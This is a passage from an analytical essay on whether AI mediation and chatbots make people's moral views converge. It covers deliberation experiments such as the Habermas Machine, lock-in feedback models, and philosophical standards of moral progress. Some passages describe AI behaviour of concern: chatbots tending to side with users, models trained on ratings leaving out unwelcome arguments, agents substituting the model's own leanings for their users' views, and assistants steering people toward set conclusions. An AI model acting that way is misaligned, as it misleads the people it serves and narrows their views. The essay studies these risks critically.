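
That conclusion is too strong. The estimated relationship was positive, and its 95% interval ran from about −0.04 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with some influence. The test also compares groups, so it would miss a slant equally strong in all of them. And it measures only which side a statement takes, not which reasons it emphasizes. In a better test, some members of the assembly would have discussed the same questions without AI.

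### Is the convergence an improvement?

Supporters of deliberative democracy believe that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind it, not just from adding up preferences (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Participants should be willing to revise their views when they hear better arguments. By this standard, convergence is an improvement only if good reasons produced it.

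The developers trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that people would endorse, whether or not those statements were accurate or morally sound. It doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

Suppose five members of a housing cooperative discuss whether to evict a tenant who has stopped paying rent. Three favor eviction and two oppose it, but all five wrongly believe that he has savings. The statement acceptable to the most members might recommend eviction after three months' notice. The minority's critiques could make the terms kinder, but nobody would correct the mistake about his savings.

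A mediator can help more when different members know different things. If one member knows that the tenant has lost his job, her critique may bring this into the revised statement for the others to consider. But the participants who read one another's opinions directly could also learn such things, and their views did not converge. A well-written synthesis may help people see how someone else's reason bears on their own position, or it may show them what the rest of the group will accept, and they go along with it. The researchers measured positions and not the reasons behind them, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

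An article in Communications of the ACM objects that the researchers also didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. It asks whether the AI simply found a "linguistic compromise" and left the underlying tensions in place. Participants' ratings changed, so the effect went beyond wording, but two people can move closer on prison policy and still think badly of each other.

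The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that the AI's apparent objectivity may have affected how participants judged its statements, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary of their response to the study. Participants' trust in the AI may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. In the voting-age example, a rule that counted only first choices would have produced a tie between "lower it to 16" and "keep it at 18", and the compromise would have come last. Someone who thinks the AI simply found the group's common ground may not realize how much the result depends on the voting rule.

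Part of the convergence may have been deference, with people accepting statements because the AI seemed impartial. All participants in the main experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, so those experiments can't show how much its apparent impartiality mattered. In the experiments on moral advice, labeling an adviser as AI or human made little difference to its influence. That makes a large effect less likely here, but a statement written on behalf of a whole group may have a different kind of authority than one adviser's opinion.

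### Does a discussion have to end in agreement?

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the Habermas Machine misrepresents the philosopher it is named after. For Habermas, people in a discussion should be open to reaching agreement, but they may still disagree, and any conclusion they reach should stay open to challenge. The Habermas Machine always ends with a group statement. Participants also can't question or answer one another, or choose the topics. A language model generated the questions, and the designers removed those they thought might provoke offensive comments.

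Some of these objections are easier to answer than others. Palomo Hernández accepts that groups could bring their own questions. The article's complaint that the system maximizes total satisfaction applies to a 2022 predecessor, which averaged predicted levels of approval, but not to the 2024 version, which uses ranked votes. A group statement can also describe a disagreement. For example, the cooperative could state that the tenant should pay what he can but that its members are divided over eviction.

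The lack of exchange is a more serious problem. A member can write that eviction would make the tenant's children homeless, but she can't ask the others how they would justify that. Palomo Hernández concludes that people who change their position do so because the machine imposes a potential agreement on them. This goes too far, since the machine's statements draw on the members' own reasons, and members can criticize or reject those statements.

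Several of the system's developers acknowledge many of its limits in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They are most hopeful about using it with large groups. A thousand residents, for example, could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level to see whether their views had been lost.

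When an AI writes statements that thousands of people can endorse, those statements may be short and bland. The AI may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and some participants may exaggerate their opinions to sway the result. Taking part privately and in writing may also do little to build trust or empathy.

The developers also say they chose not to address the quality of people's information in the original design. They suggest adding an AI assistant that supplies trustworthy facts, as briefing materials do in a deliberative poll. This would give the cooperative a chance to discover its mistake about the tenant's savings. But they warn that the assistant could also steer people toward predetermined conclusions.

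### Adding missing arguments

Other systems aim to widen a discussion instead of finding common ground. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested a chatbot called ArgumentBot in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments collected from 66 experts, picked one nobody had mentioned and asked whether the group had considered it.

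In the first experiment, groups with the bot made an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, groups with the bot averaged 16.2 to 17.4, depending on how the researchers labeled it, and groups without it averaged 15.4. These counts exclude the bot's messages but include arguments that participants repeated from it. The bot introduced three arguments per discussion, so the whole increase could have come from participants repeating one or two of them.

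The bot didn't make participation more balanced. In the second experiment, people in three of the four bot conditions rated the discussion as less representative of people's views than did people in groups without the bot. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments sometimes interrupted the conversation, and that a list of expert arguments may have made people with fringe views feel left out. They don't report whether anyone's opinion changed. A wider range of arguments gives people a better chance to improve their views but doesn't guarantee that they will.

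Xia, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly at Delft University of Technology in *Consensus or Diversity?* (2026). They were interested in group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking with one another. This happens partly because a group that already leans one way will mostly come up with arguments for that side. People may also adjust their views to fit in.

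The researchers had 16 students, in four groups of four, discuss two Dutch climate policies: requiring homeowners to make their buildings more energy-efficient, and building more wind farms in the North Sea. In one session, an AI summarized the discussion every few minutes, pointed out common ground and suggested compromises. In the other, an AI used profiles based on a survey of more than 12,000 people to identify which kind of person was missing from the conversation, then raised evidence-based objections from that person's point of view.

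Most groups' average position became more moderate with the AI that added missing views, but with the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. This was clearest in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. Students also said they learned more and understood other people's reasons better with the AI that added missing views.

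Four groups are far too few to establish a difference, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not conclusive. The consensus-seeking AI also differed from the Habermas Machine because its groups talked freely and didn't vote on statements. Still, the study illustrates a plausible risk. If one group opposes wind farms and another supports them, helping the members of each group agree could leave the two groups further apart. An AI that raises missing objections might prevent this, though a more moderate view isn't necessarily better.

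### Who would take part?

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments were paid and had already agreed to take part. Citizens invited to a real deliberation can decline, and some may do so if AI runs the discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, call this reluctance the "AI penalty". They showed 1,850 German adults descriptions of tasks such as summarizing arguments or checking facts, and randomly attributed each task to AI or to human moderators. People were willing to participate in 47% of cases when humans did the task and 40% when AI did. They also expected the discussion to be worse with AI.

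Among the 761 people who at least once said they had no interest in an AI-run discussion, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as their reason. The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky for society and smaller among those who saw it as beneficial. An AI-run assembly could therefore have the right mix of ages and incomes but too many people who are comfortable with AI. If its members converged on a view about regulating AI, a more representative group might have reached a different one.

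These respondents only read descriptions, and people may change their minds once they try such a system. In the ArgumentBot experiments, labeling the bot as AI did not significantly change the range of arguments people used. But people who never join won't have the chance to be reassured by trying it.

### AI agents that deliberate in people's place

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can then join discussions without asking her, write an opinion in her name, propose group statements and rank those proposed by other agents. The site uses the Habermas Machine's voting rule to combine the rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email invites them to check its work.

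The agents' opinions resembled one another more when the agents relied on their notes alone (average similarity 0.745 out of 1) than when they had interviewed their users about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own leanings replaced what the agent knew about its user. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from interviews about the topic, and users may have asked for interviews on topics where they had more unusual views.

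Opinions on the site can therefore become more alike even if no user changes their mind, much as posts become more uniform when AI rewrites them. Users could prevent this by correcting their agents, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site ever revised one.

It is also unclear how users' own views could improve if their agents do the deliberating. A user might learn something from reading the group's final statement, but she hasn't had to answer an objection or explain herself to someone who disagrees. Low and colleagues call it an open question whether this kind of deliberation can change the people it represents. Data from their site can't yet settle this, because the site doesn't record whether a user who edits an opinion has changed her mind or is correcting her agent's mistake.

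## Could people and models lock each other's values in?

Text that people publish with AI's help, including opinions that AI agents write in their names, may become training text for later language models. This would create a feedback loop in which developers train a model on human writing and ratings, people who talk with it adopt some of its views, and developers train the next model on what those people write and which answers they prefer. After enough rounds, a moral view might become so dominant that people rarely question it and models rarely generate objections to it, an outcome researchers call lock-in.

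Lock-in is worrying mostly because it could preserve moral mistakes. A chatbot trained on English writing from 1700 would probably have treated slavery as normal, and users who absorbed that view would have written the training text for the next chatbot.

### How fast would views converge?

Suppose that each month a person moves a fraction a of the way from her own view to the chatbot's:

- New view = old view + a × (chatbot's view − old view)

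If a is 0.05 and the chatbot's view is 5 on a ten-point scale, someone at 8 moves to 7.85 and someone at 2 moves to 2.15. The gap between them shrinks by 5%, from 6 points to 5.7. If everyone hears the same view, the standard deviation is multiplied by 1 − a, or 0.95, each month. After 20 months it is about 36% of its original size.

Users' views homogenize whether or not the chatbot learns from them, but that learning affects where their views end up. Suppose users start at an average of 5 and the chatbot starts at 7. If each month's version of the chatbot moves halfway toward the users' average, they meet at about 5.2. If it moves only 1% of the way, they meet at about 6.7, much closer to the chatbot's original view.

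A chatbot that echoes each user's own view leaves the spread of views unchanged. One that exaggerates each user's difference from the average increases the spread. For example, if the average is 5, a chatbot that exaggerates differences by half answers a user at 8 as if she were at 9.5. The standard deviation then grows by 2.5% a month.

People also hear from friends, read books and live through events. Suppose these influences push each person up or down at random every month, independently of everyone else, with a standard deviation s of 0.5 points. If everyone hears the same chatbot view, the variance changes as follows:

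- Next month's variance = (1 − a)² × this month's variance + s²
- Variance at which it settles = s² ÷ (1 − (1 − a)²)

Here the variance settles at 0.25 ÷ 0.0975, or about 2.56, so the standard deviation is 1.6. The table starts from a standard deviation of 2 and does not account for the ends of the scale.

| View the chatbot gives | Spread after 20 months | Spread in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Same view for everyone | 0.72 | 0 |
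| Each user's own view | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Each user's view, exaggerated by half | 3.28 | Keeps growing |
| Same view for everyone, plus fresh influences | 1.66 | 1.60 |

Real chatbots probably show a mix of these patterns, since they share some moral leanings with one another but also tend to take the user's side. The 5% is invented, and the true figure for ordinary use is unknown.

### When confidence feeds on itself

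In this equation, fresh influences always preserve some disagreement. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), however, describes a loop in which even a steady supply of fresh evidence doesn't prevent lock-in.

The problem is that the same opinion can be counted twice. Suppose a woman thinks eating meat is probably acceptable. A chatbot learns this view from her and many others, then tells her that eating meat is acceptable. She becomes more confident because she takes this as independent support, although it partly consists of her own opinion. The chatbot then learns from her increased confidence.

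In the mathematical version, many people and one chatbot try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each person takes a new measurement, which contains some random error, and combines all her measurements so far with the chatbot's estimate. The chatbot combines everyone's estimates. People never talk to one another. Each source counts for more the more confident it is, multiplied by how much the listener trusts it. Trust of 1 means taking the source's confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. The group locks in on a false answer if:

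- Number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot > 1

With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough for lock-in. If the product is 1.1, the weight of recycled evidence grows by 10% with every trip around the loop. After 50 trips, early evidence counts about 117 times as much as it did at first, while new measurements have only added up one by one. Chance errors in the early measurements therefore outweigh everything people learn later. If the product is 0.9, recycled evidence falls to about half a percent of its original weight after the same number of trips, and the group finds the truth.

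The two sets of equations give different results for fresh evidence because in the first, people always move 5% of the way toward the chatbot, while in the second, they give it more weight as its confidence grows, until their own evidence hardly counts.

With millions of users, the threshold looks easy to cross only if the chatbot adds up their confidence. If it averages their views instead, each of 100 users gets a hundredth of the weight. The product then equals the users' trust in the chatbot, so lock-in requires them to trust it more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to reduce their trust as a group gets larger.

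The mathematics also assumes that there is a true answer and that people can measure it, which is doubtful for moral questions. Double counting could still make people too confident in their moral views, but the proof that people end up with a false view doesn't directly apply.

### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents playing people whose opinions came from a Reddit debating forum. The simulations covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an AI "authority" read every agent's opinion and broadcast a summary, and the agents updated their views according to how much they had been told to trust it. On one topic, opinions that started in two camps were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale.

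Averaging alone would have brought the agents together near the middle, so something else pushed them outward, possibly the leanings of GPT-4.1 Nano, the small model that played both the people and the authority. The agents also received no new evidence and, unlike real people, were instructed whom to trust. The simulation therefore shows that language models can behave this way with one another, but it is weak evidence about people.

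The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts users mentioned and focused on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. They then measured how widely these concepts spread across a tree of related topics.

On this measure, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward after each of the three model updates that could be studied. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were also followed by lower diversity, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Estimates on five other measures were in the same direction, and two were significant.

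The researchers call this early-stage evidence. A sudden change at an update suggests that the new version mattered, but it doesn't show that training on users' views was the reason. The new version might have been better at certain tasks and attracted more questions about them. The measure also records which subjects people raised, not what they thought. A thousand users who argue about abortion would look uniform even if they were evenly divided. A better test would randomly assign people to otherwise identical versions trained with or without recent user data, then survey their views.

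### Are successive models getting narrower?

If the loop were already strong, each generation of models might express a narrower range of ideas than the last. In October 2026, *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, seemed to report something like this, warning of a "vicious cycle" that could cause "global knowledge collapse". The story came from a press release, University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), about a study that the university's researchers had first posted a year earlier.

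In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 language models about 155 topics, including marriage, racism and nuclear weapons, in 200 different ways. They split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. Their diversity score is roughly the number of different claims a source would contain if all its claims were equally common. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, at 2,621, while the top Google search results scored 3,110.

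Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. The press release turned this around and called GPT-5 18.7% less varied, but the correct figure in that direction is about 16%. (The true gap is probably larger, because the method understates the diversity of search.)

The study didn't test for a vicious cycle, but it found that diversity had generally increased over the previous three years in three of the four model families. That counts against the idea that models are already collapsing, though improvements in training could hide any narrowing the cycle causes. Wright and colleagues also found that models gave more diverse answers when they could consult web pages, and they warn that this benefit could disappear if AI writes most of those pages.

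The term "knowledge collapse" comes from Andrew Peterson. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes his mathematical model, in which AI leaves out information far from the average and human knowledge converges on a narrow part of the truth. Wright and colleagues measured what the models produced, not what people came to believe. Their results also might not apply to moral advice, since a chatbot might mention more facts about marriage and still give every user the same verdict on divorce.

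### Could models keep up with moral change?

Lock-in would be less of a danger if models changed along with people's moral views. In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used historical texts to test this. They collected 38 gigabytes of writing from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models for each of nine centuries to stand in for people of the time. They scored the models' values on 19 dimensions.

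Another AI system had to learn from these simulated people, century by century, in three tests:

- **Follow:** match the values of the current century.
- **Predict:** match the values of later centuries too.
- **Coevolve:** influence the simulated people while learning from them, without holding them back from the values that later centuries held.

Some methods just retrained the AI on each new century. Others projected past trends forward, as if support for a practice that had fallen from 60% to 50% would next fall to 40%. Neither approach was clearly better. With one training technique, retraining scored slightly higher on prediction (31.7 to 30.1), but the best projection method scored higher when AI and people influenced each other (39.0 to 36.7). The researchers call these results exploratory.

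The simulated people were also poor substitutes for historical ones. They didn't reflect historical trends in values very well, the researchers built them from modern models that had learned about later centuries, and nearly all the texts were in English. The scoring treats later values as the target, so it rewards an AI for anticipating change whether or not the change was for the better.

A more recent mathematical model isolates the effect of an AI that is out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, imagine that everyone has a personal assistant that learns her values and pulls her toward them. The conditions of life keep changing, so the values that suit them change too. The assistant's picture of its user is always a little old, and it holds her back. Rearranged, their formula for how many steps she lags behind is:

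- Lag = (1 ÷ her learning rate) × (1 + assistant's pull ÷ assistant's update rate)

With their standard settings (a learning rate of 0.05 and 0.1 for the other two), she lags by 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24. So an assistant that echoes its user can slow moral change without making people more alike. In these equations it delays change but doesn't stop it. A delay can be good, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that people are sometimes morally obliged to resist where their society is heading.

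But faster updating isn't always better. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study one AI that learns from everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting people's views reliably improve what society learns across a wide range of conditions, but none do if it updates too quickly.

The two results differ because of what the AI learns from. In the first, people constantly learn from changing conditions, so an assistant that updates faster picks up new information sooner. In the second, people receive evidence only once, at the start, so an AI that updates faster mostly repeats their own beliefs back to them. Frequent updates should therefore help if they bring in new experience or arguments, and may do harm if they mainly bring in opinions that earlier versions of the AI shaped.

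### What lock-in depends on

The strongest lock-in result assumes that people treat the chatbot's view as independent of their own, that the confidence people and the chatbot pass back and forth grows with each round, that everyone uses the same chatbot, and that nothing outside this loop corrects it. All four assumptions are open to challenge.

Developers might be able to reduce double counting by training models to recognize when several reports come from the same original evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that this training cut various errors by about 65% to 91% on average in simulated loops. But people would still have to recognize their own opinions when a chatbot repeats them.

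People also have other influences, including their own pasts. In a classic model by Friedkin and Johnsen, which Tomašev and colleagues discuss, people stay partly attached to their original opinions, and the group usually settles into lasting disagreement. If, in the first equation, people moved 5% of the way toward the chatbot each month and 5% of the way back to where they started, the spread of their views would fall by half and then stop shrinking. The fading effects in the political experiments suggest that people drift back.

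People's opinions can also converge without AI. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) reports preliminary results from an experiment that passed opinions through networks of people, AI agents or both. Opinions converged at first in all three networks, though the human network ended with the most diverse opinions. Human influences preserve less diversity if they come from the same source. If a woman's friends, pastor and newspaper all consult the same chatbot she uses, she hears fewer independent views than she thinks. In the equation with fresh influences, halving the size of those influences halves the spread that remains.

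Competing chatbots could preserve differences between groups, but only if the chatbots really differ, and today's models share many leanings. In the first equation, if half the public used a chatbot with a view of 3 and half used one with a view of 7, the overall standard deviation would settle at 2. With views of 4.5 and 5.5, it would settle at 0.5. Acemoglu and colleagues find that several specialized AI systems, each learning from people who know about one topic, reliably improve what society learns, while replacing them with a single system makes learning worse on at least one topic. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also supports using a variety of models.

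Developers can also deliberately revise a model's values without waiting for public opinion to change, so they could correct a mistake that most users share. This is a good reason to doubt that lock-in would be permanent. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and developers' employees read the same text and use the same models as everyone else. A bad revision would also reach all of a chatbot's users at once.

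The most hopeful objection is that models could speed up moral criticism. *ProgressGym* mentions AI that helps with moral philosophy as an alternative to learning from historical trends. By 1700, a few Pennsylvania Quakers had condemned slavery in writing. A chatbot trained on the written record of the time could have given their arguments to every slaveholder who asked it for advice, and pointed out where slaveholding conflicted with his religion. But if its developers had trained it to give answers that users rated highly, it would probably have learned to leave those arguments out.

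## When is agreement a sign of moral improvement?

Whether a fall in disagreement is a moral improvement depends on what makes a moral view better and on how people came to agree. A chatbot that persuaded everyone in 1700 to oppose slavery would have reduced disagreement as much as one that persuaded everyone to support it.

Philosophers have proposed several standards for moral improvement. To compare them, suppose Elena pays Rosa, a live-in carer, to look after Elena's mother for eight hours a day. Rosa also gets up, unpaid, whenever the mother calls at night. Elena thought this was fair because Rosa lives there rent-free, but after talking with a chatbot she believes she owes Rosa extra pay for the nights.

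### Truth and coherence

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. By this standard, Elena's view improved if she does owe Rosa the money, even if she just took the chatbot's word for it. But nobody can check a moral view against the truth directly, so a realist has to look for indirect signs that the new view is more likely to be true, such as better information or more careful reasoning. Some philosophers, including Sauer in *Moral Teleology*, doubt that realism can explain moral progress.

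In reflective equilibrium, people instead seek coherence by adjusting their principles and judgments to fit each other. The philosopher John Rawls wanted them to start from their "considered judgments", which they make when they are reasonably well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain from the answer (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*).

Elena's original view wouldn't have qualified as a considered judgment, because it saved her money. Suppose the chatbot asked whether she would expect overtime if her own employer phoned her at two in the morning. She would, which conflicts with what she thought about Rosa. To reach a narrow equilibrium, she would only have to resolve inconsistencies like this one. Rawls favored a wide equilibrium, for which she would also have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background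 knowledge such as how broken sleep affects people's health. Nobody can finish this task, but Elena can get further than she had before.

Coherence is a weak sign of moral improvement, because Elena could also remove the contradiction by deciding that nobody deserves overtime, herself included. Critics such as Richard Brandt object that a person's beliefs can fit together perfectly even when there is no reason to accept them. Defenders reply that beliefs that have survived comparison with all the relevant arguments deserve more credit than patchy, contradictory ones. This is a good defense of wide equilibrium, but a ten-minute chat probably produces only the narrow kind.

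Two people can also follow the method carefully and reach different views. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that they retrace their steps to see where they diverged and whether either made a worse decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified. By this standard, people's moral views can improve without converging.

People can also come to agree for a bad reason. The encyclopedia cites a study in which the order in which moral cases were presented influenced even professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. If a chatbot usually raises the same considerations in the same order, it might lead many users to one coherent set of views when a different order would have led them to another.

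### Full information and inclusive discussion

In ideal-observer theories, the standard for a moral view is what someone in a much better position to judge would think. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, this observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly picture everyone's experience. The observer is also consistent, dispassionate and has no personal stake, but is otherwise a normal human being. The theory would be circular if the observer's knowledge had to include moral facts.

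Elena moved closer to the ideal observer's position if the chatbot prompted her to find out how often Rosa gets up at night and she learned that it was four times. If the chatbot just made her feel guilty, she moved no closer, though she might pay Rosa the same amount in either case. No one knows everything, so no one can be sure what an ideal observer would say about Rosa's wages. The standard is more useful for comparing two states of mind than for settling a question.

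Philip Kitcher thinks morality improves when people solve problems together. In the lecture abstract *A method for moral progress* (Kitcher, 2022), he describes progress as "progress from rather than progress to". People overcome the problems of their current situation without needing a final goal. His examples are the abolition of slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. In each case, others had long ignored people's complaints. Kitcher also worries about people who have learned to accept their own mistreatment and so don't complain.

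Kitcher's remedy centers on an ideal conversation that includes everyone's perspective, according to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*. Elena's conversation falls short because Rosa, the carer, took no part in it. A chatbot can suggest what carers often want, but it can't tell Elena whether Rosa would prefer more money or two unbroken nights a week. If a million employers came to share Elena's view without hearing from a single carer, their agreement would carry little weight by Kitcher's standard.

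Real conversations can only approximate the ideal, and it isn't obvious whom to include. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, questions how large a role experts should have and sees a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. Requiring virtue could exclude Rosa's employer, for example, who may be a bad listener.

### Wider moral concern

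Peter Singer describes moral progress as an "expanding circle", in which people extend their concern from their own group to all human beings and to some animals. Elena's circle expanded if she had been considering her mother's comfort and her own budget but not Rosa's sleep.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell agree that expanding the moral circle is important, but they list ten types of progress, several of which have little to do with it. People can gain a new moral concept, such as sexual harassment, which helps victims explain what is wrong with how others treat them. People can also reason more consistently or drop a groundless prohibition, such as the one against interracial marriage.

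Wider concern can also be a mistake. Buchanan and Powell give the example of people who grant moral standing to sacred objects and seriously harm human beings as a result. Concern for strangers might weaken people's commitments to those close to them more than it should. A chatbot that always encouraged users to care about more things would therefore sometimes fail to improve their views.

Buchanan and Powell also care about how a change came about. Europe's homicide rate has fallen about fiftyfold since 1450. If it began to fall only because stronger states punished violence and trade rewarded peaceful behaviour, the change was morally welcome but was not moral progress in what they call the robust sense. Robust progress must improve people's moral capacities, such as reasoning and sympathy, or result from people using them. If Elena pays Rosa only because the chatbot warned that Rosa might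 sue, her conduct has improved, but she has not made robust moral progress.

### Is any standard neutral?

A relativist will say that choosing any of these standards means taking a side. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) points out that calling a change progress assumes there are moral standards to measure it by. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams accepts that moral progress happens but thinks people can assess it only relative to a particular moral standard or concept. The world may have become more equal, for example, but someone who cares little about equality won't see that as much of an improvement.

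Fuerstein suggests more speculatively, in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, that the idea of progress may itself depend on liberal commitments. Buchanan and Powell's list of examples of moral progress gives this some support, because it includes the acceptance of premarital sex, which many religious conservatives regard as moral decline.

When GPT-4 rewrote Indian and American comments about same-sex marriage, it strengthened appeals to equality and weakened appeals to tradition. A researcher who scored this change as widening moral concern would be siding with one group of writers against another.

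But some standards are less partisan than others. A conservative and a liberal who disagree about marriage can both want to know whether a claim about children's welfare is true, and neither wants to hold contradictory beliefs. Even a relativist can say that Elena improved by her own standards when she stopped applying one rule to her employer and another to Rosa.

The standards overlap in some of what they count as improvement. If Elena learns how often Rosa gets up at night, she is closer to full information, has better material for reflective equilibrium, and can reason better about what she owes Rosa. A realist will think she is more likely to find the right answer. Noticing the double standard and asking Rosa what the nights are like help in most of the same ways. But these gains don't always lead to a better conclusion. A selfish employer might use better information about Rosa's finances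 to work out how little she would accept.

None of the standards counts agreement as an improvement in itself. Kitcher comes closest, since the conversation he describes aims at a solution everyone can accept, but even he requires that the right people take part. Agreement might still be evidence that people have found a better view, just as five witnesses who tell the same story are better evidence than one.

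### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a result that makes this idea precise. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each person judges independently and has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows.

For example, if each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. The mistakes are scattered, so they rarely add up to a majority. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. So on a question that most people get wrong, as they once did with slavery, the majority in a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

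The theorem also requires a correct answer to exist before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that this doesn't require moral realism, because a society might have constructed its moral standards beforehand. The theorem is harder to combine with Kitcher's view, because if an inclusive discussion settles what counts as a solution, there may be no correct answer until people have had that discussion.

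Independence is the most demanding condition. People can vote in secret, without ever having met, and still make the same mistake because they read the same newspaper. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in courtrooms, where every juror relies on the same evidence. If a witness lies convincingly, adding jurors won't help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem for such situations, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong, because no group can do better than its shared evidence allows.

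Condorcet's jury theorem is about majorities and gives no reason to expect everyone to agree. In a huge group of independent people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, but about 40% of people still disagree with it. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases. They suggest treating an unexpected lack of dissent as a sign that the advisers depend on one another. The question might also just be easy, so near-unanimity alone doesn't show that something is wrong. But if agreement on a hard moral question rises from 60% to 95%, either people have become much better at judging it or something has influenced most of them at once.

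### A million people, one adviser

Statisticians have a formula for how much shared influences reduce the value of extra opinions. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit it to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. If n people judge a question, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the group is worth this many independent judges:

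- Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between people's errors (r) is 0, each person counts in full, but if it is 1, they all make the same errors and the whole group counts as one person. For large groups, the effective number of people approaches 1 ÷ r, so a million people with a correlation of only 0.1 count as about ten.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows how such a correlation can arise. Each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of that probability. With a chatbot as the opinion leader, the effective numbers are:

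| How often people copy the chatbot | Correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% of the time | 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 32% of the time | 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% of the time | 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |

The last row is plausible. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, people given opposite recommendations with arguments ended up 50 percentage points apart in their judgments. Karge's model produces the same gap if people copy the adviser half the time. But people probably copy less when they know the situation well.

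The effective number can overstate how reliable a majority vote is, because the formula describes the precision of an average, and a majority can fail more abruptly. Suppose people are right 60% of the time when they judge alone, and 32% of them copy the chatbot. When the chatbot is wrong, only the other 68% can be right, and 60% of those is 41% of the whole group, so the majority is wrong too. A majority vote of a million people is then only as reliable as the chatbot. If the chatbot is also right 60% of the time, a majority vote of ten independent people would be more reliable.

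If only 10% of people copy the chatbot, 54% are right even when it is wrong, so a very large group still gets the right answer. This stops being true once about 17% copy. That figure matches the limit in a theorem that Karge uses, which requires the chance of copying to stay below m ÷ (1 + m), where m is the chance that someone who doesn't copy chooses the right answer minus the chance that they choose the wrong one (here 60% − 40%, or 0.2).

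A more accurate chatbot only partly solves this problem. If it is right 90% of the time, people who copy it will make fewer mistakes than they would alone. But a majority that depends on it will still be wrong in the other 10% of cases, and people can't identify those cases from the size of the majority.

Real chatbots differ somewhat from an opinion leader who gives everyone the same verdict. They may answer differently depending on how a question is worded, and they often side with the user. Both tendencies lower the correlation between users, so agreement among users is somewhat better evidence than the table implies, although a chatbot that sides with everyone is not a very reliable guide.

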